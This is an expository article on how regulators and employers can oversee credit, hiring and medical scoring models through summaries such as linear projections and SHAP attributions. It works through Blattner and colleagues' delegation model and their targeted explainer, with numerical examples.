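# Designing model summaries and explanations for human oversight of AI systems

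## Why overseers see only part of a model

Lenders, employers and hospitals increasingly score people with models fitted to past records. A lender, for example, enters an applicant's credit history and gets back an estimated chance of repayment. Someone other than the builder often has to set conditions on such a model. A bank regulator may suspect that a lender's model understates risk, or an insurer may suspect that a hospital's model overstates the risk of heart attack and so leads to needless tests. Computer scientists who work on explaining models, and economists and lawyers who work on regulating them, face the same practical question of what the outside party can learn about the model and what she can do with it.

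An overseer is a person or body that sets conditions on a model built by someone else. The developer builds and chooses the model. Economists call the two the principal and the agent. Most of what follows uses the example of a regulator and a lender from *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021). The lender uses boosted trees to compute a credit score from 518 variables in credit bureau files, including past defaults, balances and flags for missing entries. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each resulting group a score. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In the main version of the study, the regulator can take in how the score changes with five of the 518 variables.

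No realistic number, let alone five, would bring her close to seeing the whole prediction function, which is the rule, however complex, by which a trained model turns inputs into a score. With two yes-or-no inputs, she could write the rule out as a table of four entries. With 20, the table would need more than a million entries, and with 518, the number of entries would be 156 digits long. The trees store the rule far more compactly than a table would, but even with a copy of them, she could look up any single applicant's score and still not know how the lender treats applicants in general.

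Complexity is one obstacle and secrecy is another, since the lender may regard the score as proprietary. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, likewise say that the decision model is either incomprehensible to the people concerned or secret. In slides for a 2021 talk, Blattner and colleagues combine both into a single constraint, under which the regulator either cannot process the full score or does not get to see it. The difference doesn't affect their mathematics, but it matters in practice because a law can end secrecy but cannot make 518 variables easy to grasp. Access to the full score would also let a regulator compute her own summary of it instead of having to accept the lender's.

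Cost can also limit what overseers see. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) points out that checking a trained model may require access to the training data and the evaluation of a very complex process, so a regulator with a small budget may prefer to wait and count bad loans. But the number of bad loans depends on who applied and how the economy did, as well as on the lender's conduct, and by the time the loans go bad, the harm has already happened. Unlike a loan officer's judgement, a trained model exists in full before the first loan is made, so even a partial inspection at that stage has some value.

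The overseer therefore works with a summary, which is a reduced description of a prediction function. Many different functions can share the same summary. An explainer is the procedure that turns a prediction function into a summary. Blattner and colleagues call the output an "explanation", though five numbers explain less than that word implies.

### Mean squared error and the linear projection

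Most explainers use a measure of how far one set of numbers is from another. Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant 0.9, where 1 means repayment and 0 means default. If the applicant repays, the error is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. If the applicant defaults, the error is 0.9 and its square is 0.81. The mean squared error is the average of these squares over all applicants. Squaring keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. About 85 percent of the cardholders in the credit data repaid, so scoring everybody 0.85 would give a mean squared error of about 0.13. The boosted trees of Blattner and colleagues reach 0.093 on cases kept out of training.

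Linear regression is a way of finding a weighted sum that comes as close as possible to some target. One chooses a few variables, and the procedure returns a constant and one weight per variable, namely those with the smallest mean squared error. Ordinarily the target is an outcome in the world, such as repayment. For a linear projection, the summary at the centre of the lender and regulator model, the target is the model's own score:

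$$e f = \arg\min_{\beta}\; E\big[(f(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for an applicant with characteristics $x$, $x_S$ contains the few chosen variables and a constant, $\beta$ contains the weights, and $E$ is the average over applicants. The error in this formula is the distance between the summary and the model, so a regulator could have a perfect summary of a model that predicts repayment badly.

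In the 2023 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues compute a real projection by regressing the lender's predicted probability of default on five variables. The constant is 0.15, the average prediction. The weight on the percentage of credit accounts that were ever delinquent is 0.26, and the weight on the number of accounts that were ever sixty or more days late is −0.27. The other three variables flag missing entries, such as the absence of any debt collection on file, and their weights are all close to zero. The −0.27 weight is negative even though people with more late accounts default more often in the data, probably because the two delinquency variables overlap heavily and the regression uses one to correct for the other. A regulator who read only that weight would conclude that the lender rewards missed payments.

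### Other reduced views

A linear projection is one kind of surrogate model, a simple model that stands in for a complex one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the term "explanation model" for any interpretable approximation of the original model. The regulator's surrogate might instead be a single tree with three questions (any account sixty days late? any unpaid collection? a credit limit above some amount?) that comes close to the lender's scores for most applicants. A surrogate can also cover only cases similar to a given one. LIME, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee describe, removes or replaces parts of a case in many combinations, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, in which the versions nearest the original count most. The weights may then differ greatly from one applicant to the next.

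Variable importance is cruder. It gives each variable a single number for how much the model relies on it, and the overseer sees a ranking. For trees, a common version is gain, the amount by which splits on a variable reduce the squared error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) illustrates a problem with gain using two toy disease models. In the first, the risk score is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more in that model. Assume the four possible groups of patients are equally common. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, and the cough split reduces the mean squared error by 800. The second tree splits on cough first, which reduces the error by only 625, and then on fever, which reduces it by 800. Cough therefore gets a lower importance score in the model where it matters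 more, because of its position in the tree. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) calls measures with this defect inconsistent and finds it in the standard methods of the time.

The proposed remedy was SHAP, now among the best-known forms of feature attribution. A feature attribution is a number for each input feature that is meant to state its contribution to one prediction. SHAP borrows its rule from the theory of cooperative games, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players. Take the first disease model and a patient with both symptoms. Before anything is known about the patient the expected score is 20, and the model's output is 80, which leaves 60 points to divide. Learning of the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning of the cough then raises it to 80: 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. In the other order the numbers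 change places. SHAP averages over all the orders, and each symptom gets 30. In the second model the same procedure gives fever 30 and cough 35, so the attribution rises with the influence. For $M$ features the average takes the form

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in the set $S$, and the sum runs over all sets without feature $i$.

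Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only this rule meets three conditions. The effects add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never shrinks when its contribution grows or stays the same. People also seem to find the division natural. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a test in which 34 participants saw the first disease model and divided the 60 points themselves, and the most common answer was an equal split. Two symptoms are an easy case, though, and it is much less clear what an overseer may infer from attributions over hundreds of features.

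All these views concern a model's inputs and output. A neural network also computes layers of intermediate numbers between the two, and researchers try to identify internal features, which are patterns in those numbers that respond to something recognisable. A summary can then list the features that were most active on a given case. For a credit applicant, the list might read "many recent card applications, strong; short credit history, moderate". The labels are a researcher's interpretation, and a feature can be very active but have little effect on the final score.

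### Two models with one summary

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a lender that knows only whether each applicant has a past default and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which is credit secured on their house. They suppose that the credit line is a good sign in ordinary times and a bad sign in a downturn. The regulator worries about downturns, so it wants the credit line to count against the applicant. The two invented scoring models below estimate the chance of repayment for each kind of applicant to that lender.

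| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No past default, no credit line | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| No past default, credit line | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Past default, no credit line | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Past default, credit line | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the regulator sees a projection of the score onto past default. Under both models, applicants without a past default average 0.90 and those with one average 0.60. Both regressions therefore return a constant of 0.90 and a weight of −0.30, and she can't tell from them which model the lender is using. But if the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.85, the applicants rejected despite having no past default are those without a credit line under Model A and those with one under Model B.

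Computing the projections more carefully would not help, since both are already exactly right. Specifying a function here takes four numbers and the summary keeps two, so the lender can vary the other two without changing the summary. In general, two functions have the same linear projection whenever the difference between them averages zero and is uncorrelated with every chosen variable. With 518 variables and a summary of six numbers, there is enormous room for such differences. Attributions lose information in the same way. A score that starts at −40 and adds 60 for each symptom, whether or not the other is present, would also produce attributions of 30 points each for fever and cough, even though neither symptom has any effect alone in the original model.

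A summary can still be useful if it shows what the overseer cares about. If the regulator sees a projection onto the credit line instead, the weight is +0.18 for Model A and −0.18 for Model B, so she can tell them apart. By the usual standard this is the worse summary, because it accounts for about 26 percent of the variation in either model's scores, against 73 percent for the projection onto past default. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a summary shows what the overseer cares about. Blattner and colleagues criticize much of the work on explanation tools for deriving methods from general axioms without asking what anyone wants the explanation for.

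The regulator may not be able to act on what she sees. If she sees the weight on the credit line, she can require that it be no higher than zero. She cannot set that rule from a ranking by importance, because the ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. It would be identical for Models A and B, in which the credit line matters equally but in opposite directions. The attributions for one rejected applicant might settle that applicant's complaint without giving the regulator a condition to impose on all of the lender's loans. Her options also depend on when she receives the information. Gillis and colleagues separate rules that apply before training, to the trained model before its use, and to the results afterwards. A summary of the trained model can reach the regulator at the middle stage, when she can still refuse the score before anyone has been turned down for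 a loan.

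## How interests diverge, and what a rule about a summary can control

A regulator who can refuse a score before it is used must still decide what justifies refusing it. Some bad scores are mistakes that the lender would be glad to correct. A rule is needed when the lender is content with a score but the regulator isn't. Blattner and colleagues make this difference precise by comparing the prediction functions that each party would choose if it could choose freely.

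They assume that the developer wants the lowest possible mean squared error. His best score for an applicant with characteristics $x$ is the average outcome among applicants with those characteristics, such as the share who repay. These scores define his preferred function, $f_D$. The overseer has her own preferred function, $f_O$, and her loss is the average squared distance between the actual score and $f_O$. Her average may give some kinds of cases more weight than the developer does. So the two can disagree about the preferred function, the weights, or both.

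### Different targets and different weights

In a model shift, the overseer and the developer want different scores for the same cases. For example, suppose the home-equity credit line raises an applicant's chance of repayment by 0.10 in ordinary times and lowers it by 0.10 in a downturn. The lender must set the score before anyone knows which will come. If the lender gives the downturn a weight of 20 percent, it wants the credit line to add 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 to the applicant's score. A regulator who worries only about the downturn wants the credit line to subtract 0.10.

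Such a difference often has a financial cause. In a 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues describe doctors who prefer a model that overstates everyone's heart attack risk by the same amount, because insurers pay per test or because the doctors fear malpractice suits. They also describe a lender who earns high fees from customers with heavily used credit lines and wants to score them too generously. In both examples the developer wants a less accurate score. The overseer can also be the one who wants this, and the mathematics is the same.

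In a covariate shift (covariates are input variables), both parties want the same score for each case but weight the cases differently. In Blattner and colleagues' example, a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor. The vendor tuned the tool on its own sample of patients, but the hospital cares about the patients it sees. If people over 80 make up 10 percent of the vendor's sample and 40 percent of the hospital's patients, errors on them hurt the hospital more than the vendor. Both still want an 85-year-old with a given history to get a score equal to her actual risk. A vendor that can score every kind of patient accurately will therefore do so in its own interest, and the hospital will have no reason to object.

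That agreement depends on two conditions. The vendor's sample must include every kind of patient the hospital sees, because the vendor has no reason of his own to score a missing kind correctly. He must also have plenty of data. With a limited sample, he has to choose which patients to fit closely and which to fit roughly, a problem Blattner and colleagues set aside. If the sample has only a few dozen patients over 80, the hospital and the vendor could well disagree about how closely to fit them.

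### The hiring example

The third case is an employer who leaves the scoring of job applicants to a hiring manager. The manager wants scores that predict performance on the job. The employer wants that too, but she also wants to avoid a large difference between the average scores of men and women. Blattner and colleagues illustrate it with two yes-or-no variables: $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a degree, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a gap in the résumé. Half of the applicants have a degree, 30 percent have a gap, and the two are independent. With invented coefficients, let the manager's preferred score be

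$$f_D(x)=0.5+0.2\,(x_1-\tfrac12)-0.2\,(x_2-0.3)+0.1\,(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-0.3).$$

Subtracting ½ and 0.3 makes each term after the first average zero, so 0.5 is the average score. On average, a degree adds 0.2 and a gap subtracts 0.2. Because of the last term, a gap lowers the score by 0.15 for graduates and by 0.25 for everyone else. The employer agrees with all of this except the weight on the gap, which she wants to be −0.05.

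| Applicant | Share of applicants | Manager's preferred score | Employer's preferred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | 35% | 0.645 | 0.600 |
| Degree, gap | 15% | 0.495 | 0.600 |
| No degree, no gap | 35% | 0.475 | 0.430 |
| No degree, gap | 15% | 0.225 | 0.330 |

This is a model shift, because the two want different scores for the same people. In their Proposition 2, Blattner and colleagues prove the less obvious result that a preference about the averages of two groups turns into a preference about each applicant's score.

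### Why a preference about group averages is a model shift

Suppose that the employer minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty, and that the penalty is a number $\lambda$ times the amount by which men's average score exceeds women's. Let $g(x)$ be the share of men among applicants with characteristics $x$, and $\bar g$ the share of men among all applicants. To get the men's average, one counts each kind of applicant in proportion to the men it contains, which gives $E[f(x)\,g(x)]/\bar g$. The women's average is $E[f(x)(1-g(x))]/(1-\bar g)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

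$$E\!\left[f(x)\,\frac{g(x)-\bar g}{\bar g(1-\bar g)}\right].$$

So the penalty on the group difference is a sum of small charges on individual scores. A high score for a kind of applicant that is mostly male costs the employer something, and a high score for a kind that is mostly female earns her something. For each $x$ she wants the score that minimises

$$(f(x)-f_D(x))^2+\lambda f(x)\,\frac{g(x)-\bar g}{\bar g(1-\bar g)}.$$

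Setting the derivative with respect to the score to zero gives her target:

$$f_O(x)=f_D(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\big(g(x)-\bar g\big).$$

Completing the square shows that her loss equals the average of $(f(x)-f_O(x))^2$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on the scores. She therefore ranks all prediction functions, not just the best one, in the same order as someone who has no interest in groups and whose target is $f_O$.

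The employer's −0.05 can arise as follows. Suppose half of the applicants are men, and men make up 65 percent of those without a gap and 15 percent of those with one, with or without a degree. If $\lambda$ is 0.15, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.15/(2 × 0.25) = 0.3. Her target is then lower than the manager's by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 for applicants without a gap and higher by 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 for those with one, which matches the differences in the table. Men are ahead by 0.084 on average under the manager's scores and by 0.021 under hers.

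This works without including an applicant's gender in the score. The adjustment depends on the résumé, so a man with a gap gains as much as a woman with one. But with a linear penalty, the men's lead disappears at a $\lambda$ of 0.2, and above that the employer would want women to be ahead, because the penalty becomes a reward that grows without limit. Blattner and colleagues chose the linear form because it fits easily into the rest of their theory, and they mention a squared penalty as an alternative. Its pull towards equality weakens as the difference shrinks, so the employer would never want to overshoot.

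### Divergence, error and private information

A weight of −0.2 on résumé gaps might also be a mistake. The manager may have had only a handful of past employees with gaps, two of whom did badly. He would want to know about the mistake as much as the employer would, so the remedy is more data or a second opinion, rather than a rule designed to restrain him.

Hiring results that look discriminatory don't prove that the manager's aims are to blame, because the results also depend on who applied, as the number of bad loans does. A rule that punishes such results in every case has a drawback even when the developer shares the overseer's aims. Blattner and colleagues argue that, to ensure a small disparity whatever the mix of applicants, the developer may build a model that rejects qualified people from one group.

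Private information is a separate issue. The manager has performance records that the employer has never seen. If the two wanted the same thing, her ignorance would do no harm, and she should leave the scoring to him. It becomes a problem when their interests diverge, because he can then defend the −0.2 by citing records she can't check.

This problem doesn't arise in the version of the model that Blattner and colleagues solve. The overseer knows the joint distribution of characteristics and outcomes, and her only limitation is that she can't take in or regulate the full prediction function. This combination is strange, since someone who knew that much could in principle write the scores herself. Blattner and colleagues justify it as a way to separate the effects of complexity from those of private information. Few regulators know as much as this overseer, so the results are best read as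 showing what a rule about a summary can achieve under favourable conditions.

### The delegation game

The overseer moves first. She has some idea of what the training data may show, and she announces which summaries she will accept. The developer then receives the data, trains his model and chooses whichever function he likes best among those with an acceptable summary. If $e f$ is the summary of $f$ and $B$ is the set of summaries she accepts, he may choose from

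$$\{f : e f\in B\}.$$

She pays the developer nothing for choosing well. The 2021 draft includes an explicit audit, with a penalty so large that the developer never risks failing it. Both versions also assume that the summary is true, which is a large assumption when the developer supplies it.

This is a delegation problem of the kind Bengt Holmström set out in 1984. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, the principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and an agent who alone observes the state of the world picks one of them. A head office might let a branch manager set any price between two limits. Wider limits let the manager make more use of what he knows about local customers, but also give him more room to use it for his own ends. In Blattner and colleagues' version, the overseer can only accept or reject a summary of the function. She can't reject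 individual functions, so when she accepts a summary, she permits every function that shares it. If the summary reproduced the function completely, the problem would be the same as Holmström's.

The model is also related to the theory of multitasking, which Holmström developed with Paul Milgrom in the 1990s. In that theory, an agent has several tasks, and the principal sees the results of some more clearly than others. The problem is mostly how to pay the agent, given what the principal can see. Blattner and colleagues treat each dimension of the scoring rule as a separate hidden task and ask which ones the principal should look at.

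The delegation game differs from Bayesian persuasion, the theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow put forward in 2011. In persuasion, one party designs the evidence another will see to influence their decision, as a prosecutor might choose which tests to order before a trial. In the delegation game, the overseer designs what she herself will see, and the developer adapts his model because he knows she will look. If the data distribution is known, she learns nothing from the summary, since it contains the numbers she demanded. It is useful to her because he had to change the model to produce them.

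### What the overseer controls and what the developer keeps

Proposition 1 of Blattner and colleagues describes how the developer responds when the summary is a linear projection. Take any score function and regress it on the summary variables $x_S$, which include a constant. The function equals the fitted linear part plus a remainder:

$$f(x)=x_S'\beta+r(x),\qquad E[r(x)\,x_S]=0.$$

The condition on the right follows from least squares. If the remainder were still correlated with one of the summary variables, a different weight on that variable would fit the score better, so the current weights would not be the least-squares solution.

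Now let the overseer demand the coefficients $\beta$. The developer may combine them with any remainder he likes. His preferred function splits in the same way, into $x_S'\beta_D$ and $r_D(x)$, and what he loses by departing from it is

$$E[(f-f_D)^2]=E\big[(x_S'(\beta-\beta_D))^2\big]+E\big[(r-r_D)^2\big].$$

Multiplying out the square also produces a cross term, the average product of the change in the linear part and the change in the remainder. It is zero, because neither remainder is correlated with any summary variable. The overseer's demand fixes the loss from the coefficients, and nothing the developer does can reduce it. He can bring the loss from the remainder down to zero by keeping the remainder he wanted all along. So he chooses

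$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta+r_D(x).$$

She fully controls the projected part, but only that part. In practice, he can build the model he would have built anyway and add a linear correction.

Under a model shift, her own loss splits in the same way, so her best demand is $\beta_O$, the projection of her own target. Her remaining loss is $E[(r_D-r_O)^2]$, where $r_O$ is the remainder of her target. This loss is the part of the disagreement that the summary variables don't capture.

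In the hiring example, let the employer see a projection of the score onto the degree alone. Under the manager's preferred scores, graduates average 0.60 and everyone else averages 0.40. Under her own preferred scores the averages are also 0.60 and 0.40, because the two agree about degrees. She demands the summary that he would have delivered without any rule, and he goes on to use

$$r_D(x)=-0.2\,(x_2-0.3)+0.1\,(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-0.3)$$

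as before. Applicants with a gap still get 0.105 less than she wants, and those without one get 0.045 more. Her loss is 0.15² × 0.21, or about 0.0047, exactly what it would be with no oversight. (The 0.21 is the variance of the gap variable, 0.3 × 0.7.)

She can't change how the manager treats gaps indirectly either. If she required an average score of 0.55, the scores of applicants with a gap would move closer to her target, but those of the other applicants, who are more numerous and already score higher than she wants, would move further away. Her loss would rise by 0.0025. To do that, she needs a summary that includes gaps or something related to them, so the choice of variables determines what she can control.

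The rule does work on what it covers. Suppose the manager preferred a weight of 0.3 on the degree and the employer still wanted 0.2. She would demand 0.2 and he would comply. He would treat gaps just as he did before and would not make up for the lost 0.1 elsewhere.

### When the developer can compensate elsewhere

He doesn't do so, because the cross term is zero, but that result depends on several assumptions. One is that he minimises squared error. Suppose instead he cares only about whom he invites to an interview, and he invites everyone who scores at least 0.5. Without any demands from the employer, he invites only the graduates without a gap. The employer now switches to a summary on the gap and demands an average score of 0.5 with a weight of −0.05. Applicants without a gap must then average 0.515, and those with one must average 0.465.

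A manager who minimised squared error would respond with the scores in the employer's column of the table, and graduates with a gap would get an interview with a score of 0.600. A manager who cares only about invitations can give everyone with a gap 0.465, leave graduates without a gap at 0.645, and lower non-graduates without a gap to 0.385. Both averages then meet the employer's demand, and he still invites the same people as before.

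Blattner and colleagues do consider preferences about decisions. They expect similar results if one applies their model directly to who gets hired, tested or lent to, but they don't prove it. In this example, a summary of the invitations would help. It would show that half of the applicants without a gap were invited and none of those with a gap were, and the employer could make a rule about that. Overseers who care about decisions have reason to ask for a summary of the decisions, even when the developer's model produces a score.

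For the cross term to vanish, the developer's loss must also give each case the same weight as the regression does. Suppose a manager prefers a degree weight of 0.3 and cares only about accuracy for applicants without a gap, because he rarely hires anyone else. If the employer demands 0.2, he can keep 0.3 for the 70 percent of applicants without a gap and use about −0.03 for the other 30 percent, which gives the required average. All of the harm from the rule falls on applicants with a gap, whose degrees now count slightly against them.

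The result still holds when the input variables are correlated. If gaps were more common among people without a degree, the coefficient in a regression on the degree alone would include part of the penalty for gaps. The employer would then control the difference in average scores between graduates and non-graduates, whatever its cause, and the manager couldn't use the gap variable to restore that difference without breaking the rule. He could still penalise gaps as he liked within each group.

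He also needs a flexible enough kind of model. Blattner and colleagues assume that adding a linear term to any function he can build gives another function he can build. Boosted trees come close to this in practice. A manager limited to a single tree with three questions could not use the corrected score, because it would no longer be such a tree. He would have to search for a compromise, which could well affect how he treats gaps.

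Finally, the overseer must know the distribution of the data. A projection is an average over some population, so the same function can have different projections in different populations. If 60 percent of applicants without a degree had a gap instead of 30 percent, their average under the manager's scores would be 0.325 instead of 0.40. The employer would find the wrong summary even though the manager had changed nothing. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the training data from the state of the world at deployment because the firm chooses its model using the training data, but the model's effects on people depend on the state of the world at deployment.

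Demanding exact coefficients is also risky when the employer doesn't know the distribution. If she can't say what the performance records will show about degrees, she might accept any weight between 0.1 and 0.3. The separation of coefficients and remainder still holds, so the manager picks the permitted weight closest to the one he prefers and keeps his remainder. If he reports 0.25, the employer can't tell whether the records support that weight or whether they support 0.15 and he likes graduates. A narrower range would restrain a manager who favors graduates, but it would also stop an honest one from using what the records show.

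## Choosing a summary that targets the divergence

A summary of scores by degree gave the employer no control over how the manager treats résumé gaps, the only thing they disagreed about. She should have asked about gaps. That is easy to see with two variables, but a regulator who can take in only five of 518 variables needs a method for choosing which five.

Blattner and colleagues compare two such methods. The agnostic explainer preserves as much as possible of the model's average behaviour. If the overseer can take in at most $k$ variables, it uses the set $S$ that solves

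$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\min_{\beta}\;E\big[(f_D(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

The inner minimum is an ordinary regression of the developer's preferred scores on one set of variables, and the outer minimum picks the set with the smallest error. Many existing explanation tools have the same aim. The targeted explainer instead captures the difference between the developer's and the overseer's preferred functions:

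$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\min_{\beta}\;E\big[(f_D(x)-f_O(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

An overseer who has to choose the variables before the training data exist averages the error over all the data sets she considers possible.

### Why the targeted explainer leaves the smallest loss

Blattner and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the targeted explainer is the overseer's best choice under a model shift, provided that the developer can use any function. Most of the proof is in Proposition 1. Once the overseer demands her best coefficients, her only remaining loss is the part of the disagreement, $f_D-f_O$, that the summary variables don't capture. The best set of variables is the one that minimizes this part, regardless of how well it accounts for $f_D$ alone, and the targeted explainer finds that set.

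In the hiring example the two variables are independent, so each contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the manager's scores. His weights on the degree and the gap are both 0.2 in absolute value. The degree accounts for more of the variance only because half of the applicants have a degree and 30 percent have a gap, and a yes-or-no variable varies most when the split is even.

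| Summary variable | Variation in the manager's scores it accounts for | Variation in the disagreement it accounts for | Employer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0047 |
| Gap | 0.2² × 0.21 = 0.0084 | 0.15² × 0.21 = 0.0047 | 0 |

The agnostic explainer picks the degree, which leaves the employer no better off than with no rule. The targeted explainer picks the gap. The employer then requires an average score of 0.5 and a weight of −0.05 on the gap. The manager complies by adding $0.15\,(x_2-0.3)$ to his score. He keeps his weight on the degree and his interaction term, and since the employer agrees with both, every applicant gets the score she wanted.

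The two explainers can also be the same. If the employer wanted every score to be halfway between the manager's score and the average, the disagreement would be proportional to his scores, and the same variable would explain most of both. Under a covariate shift, the choice of explainer doesn't matter because the manager and the employer don't disagree about scores.

### Predicting the group instead of the outcome

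For an overseer who dislikes a difference between group averages, the targeted explainer takes a simpler form. The employer's target differs from the manager's by a fixed multiple of $g(x)-\bar g$, the share of men among applicants with characteristics $x$ minus their share of all applicants. The multiple scales the error of every set of variables equally, so it can't change which set is best. The regression's constant takes care of $\bar g$. She is left with the task of predicting $g(x)$. She can use each applicant's actual gender, $G$, in its place (1 for men, 0 for women), because the variation of individuals around $g(x)$ adds the same amount to the error whichever variables she picks. This gives Corollary 1, in which the best set solves

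$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\min_{\beta}\;E\big[(G-x_S'\beta)^2\big].$$

So the employer should look at the variables that best predict whether an applicant is a man, regardless of how well they predict performance. She can choose them before seeing any performance records or deciding how large her penalty $\lambda$ should be, since she needs both only for the coefficients. She does need to know the gender of a sample of applicants, even though the scoring model never uses it.

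A weak prediction of gender can be good enough. In the example, the gap accounts for only 21 percent of the variation in gender but all of the disagreement, because nothing else on the résumé helps predict gender. A regulator who gets a poor fit from this regression should check whether more variables would improve it before giving up on the summary.

### From two targets to a corrected model

The procedure that Blattner and colleagues follow has five steps.

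1. Estimate the developer's preferred function $f_D$ and the overseer's preferred function $f_O$ from the training data. They fit both with boosted trees.
2. Subtract one from the other for every case.
3. Select the $k$ variables that best account for the difference.
4. Regress $f_O$ on those variables and demand the resulting coefficients, $\beta_O$.
5. Correct the developer's model by projection. If the same regression on his own scores gives $\beta_D$, the corrected score is $f_D(x)+x_S'(\beta_O-\beta_D)$.

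In Blattner and colleagues' two credit applications, the difference reduces to a yes-or-no fact about each borrower, such as membership of a minority group. They therefore select the variables that predict this fact and do not need to do the subtraction.

Selection is the hard step. There are about 305 billion ways to choose five variables out of 518, too many to try them all. Blattner and colleagues therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that charges for the size of the weights. With $d(x)$ for the difference between the two targets, it minimises

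$$E\big[(d(x)-x'\beta)^2\big]+\nu\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The penalty is $\nu$ for each unit of weight, including the first. If a variable improves the fit by less than $\nu$ per unit of weight, its weight is exactly zero, so it drops out. Raising $\nu$ removes more variables, and one stops when $k$ are left.

In the hiring example, we first rescale both variables to a standard deviation of 1, as Blattner and colleagues do with theirs, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. The manager's weights are then 0.100 on the degree and −0.092 on the gap. For independent variables, LASSO moves each weight towards zero by half of $\nu$. At $\nu=0.19$, the degree keeps a weight of 0.005 and the gap's weight falls to zero, so LASSO on the manager's scores selects the degree. For the disagreement, the starting weights are 0 on the degree and −0.069 on the gap, so LASSO can select only the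 gap. We use these shrunken weights only to pick the variables, and the coefficients in steps 4 and 5 come from ordinary regressions.

LASSO is a shortcut and doesn't always find the best set. The five variables it selected for the regulator who dislikes group differences include two flags for missing entries about the same premium bank card, one for its balance and one for its credit line. To four decimal places, the two flags have the same correlations with default and with group membership. They are practically one variable, so the regulator would probably do better to replace one of them with something else.

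Gillis and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind may also cost a regulator more to apply than one that permits a fixed set of functions, such as simple ones. The coefficients in step 4 change whenever the training data do, which makes compliance harder to check.

### What the overseer has to know

The theorem takes the overseer's target as given. An employer who can put a number on her dislike of group differences can calculate her target from it. Many overseers can't be so exact. A regulator who worries about a downturn, for example, has to predict which borrowers would default in it. Blattner and colleagues assume the answer in their credit study, but a real regulator would need a stress test or records from an earlier recession.

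Choosing variables depends only on the difference between the two functions, so she doesn't need to know both equally well. If the functions differ by group, she needs to know who belongs to which group. If a lender inflates scores for customers who pay high fees, she needs to know roughly which customers those are. Setting the coefficients requires more knowledge, because she has to work out what her own target implies for each variable.

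A few variables must also account for much of the disagreement. If it were spread evenly over 50 independent variables, the best five would account for only a tenth of it. Real credit variables overlap heavily, so five of them can stand in for many others, but this isn't guaranteed. A summary can also miss disagreements about how variables interact. Suppose the manager and the employer agreed about degrees and gaps on average and disagreed only about whether a gap should count less for graduates. That disagreement is uncorrelated with either variable, so a summary that included both would not reduce it. When no summary can capture enough of the disagreement, the overseer may prefer to insist on a simple model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

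She can also construct a variable for the summary, such as a flag for graduates with a gap, or any other quantity she can compute from the inputs. The algebra is the same. The ideal constructed variable is the disagreement itself, since a regression of $f_D-f_O$ on $f_D-f_O$ leaves no error. For a group difference, fixing the score's coefficient on $g(x)$ is equivalent to fixing the difference between men's and women's average scores. Suppose the employer requires only that men's average score exceed women's by exactly 0.021, as it does under her preferred scores. The smallest change the manager can make to comply is to lower the score of everyone without a gap by 0.045 and raise the score of everyone with one by 0.105, which again gives the employer the scores she wanted.

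Even if one number can do this, one reason for her to use five variables is that a single average is easier to satisfy without changing anything important. A manager who cares only about whom he invites could subtract 0.3 from the scores of non-graduates without a gap. They are mostly men, so the lead would fall to 0.021, but the invitations would stay the same because he already rejects them. Coefficients on several variables leave him fewer ways to do this, though they don't rule it out. In the 2024 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues describe targeted regulation broadly enough to cover either approach. Their example targets are excess false positives and racial disparities.

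### A squared penalty

Corollary 1 assumes a penalty proportional to the group difference. Blattner and colleagues caution that under a squared penalty, it could be better to choose variables that matter for both group membership and the outcome. They see a connection with double selection, which economists use to estimate the effect of a treatment. This method keeps every variable related to either the treatment or the outcome, to avoid missing one that distorts the comparison.

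When the employer knows the distribution of the data, the form of the penalty turns out not to affect her choice. Let $\Delta$ be men's lead under the manager's preferred scores, and let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the square of the lead. Let $A$ be the amount of variation in $(g(x)-\bar g)/(\bar g(1-\bar g))$ that the chosen variables account for. The coefficients that suit her best reduce the lead to $\Delta/(1+\lambda A)$ and leave her with a loss of

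$$\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{1+\lambda A}.$$

Whatever $\lambda$ and $\Delta$ are, this loss is smallest when $A$ is largest, so she again wants the best predictors of gender. The outcome can matter if she has to choose before she knows how men's and women's résumés differ, because she then averages the loss over the possible data sets. Data sets with a large initial lead count for more, and the size of the lead depends on what predicts performance.

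### When the overseer doesn't know where interests diverge

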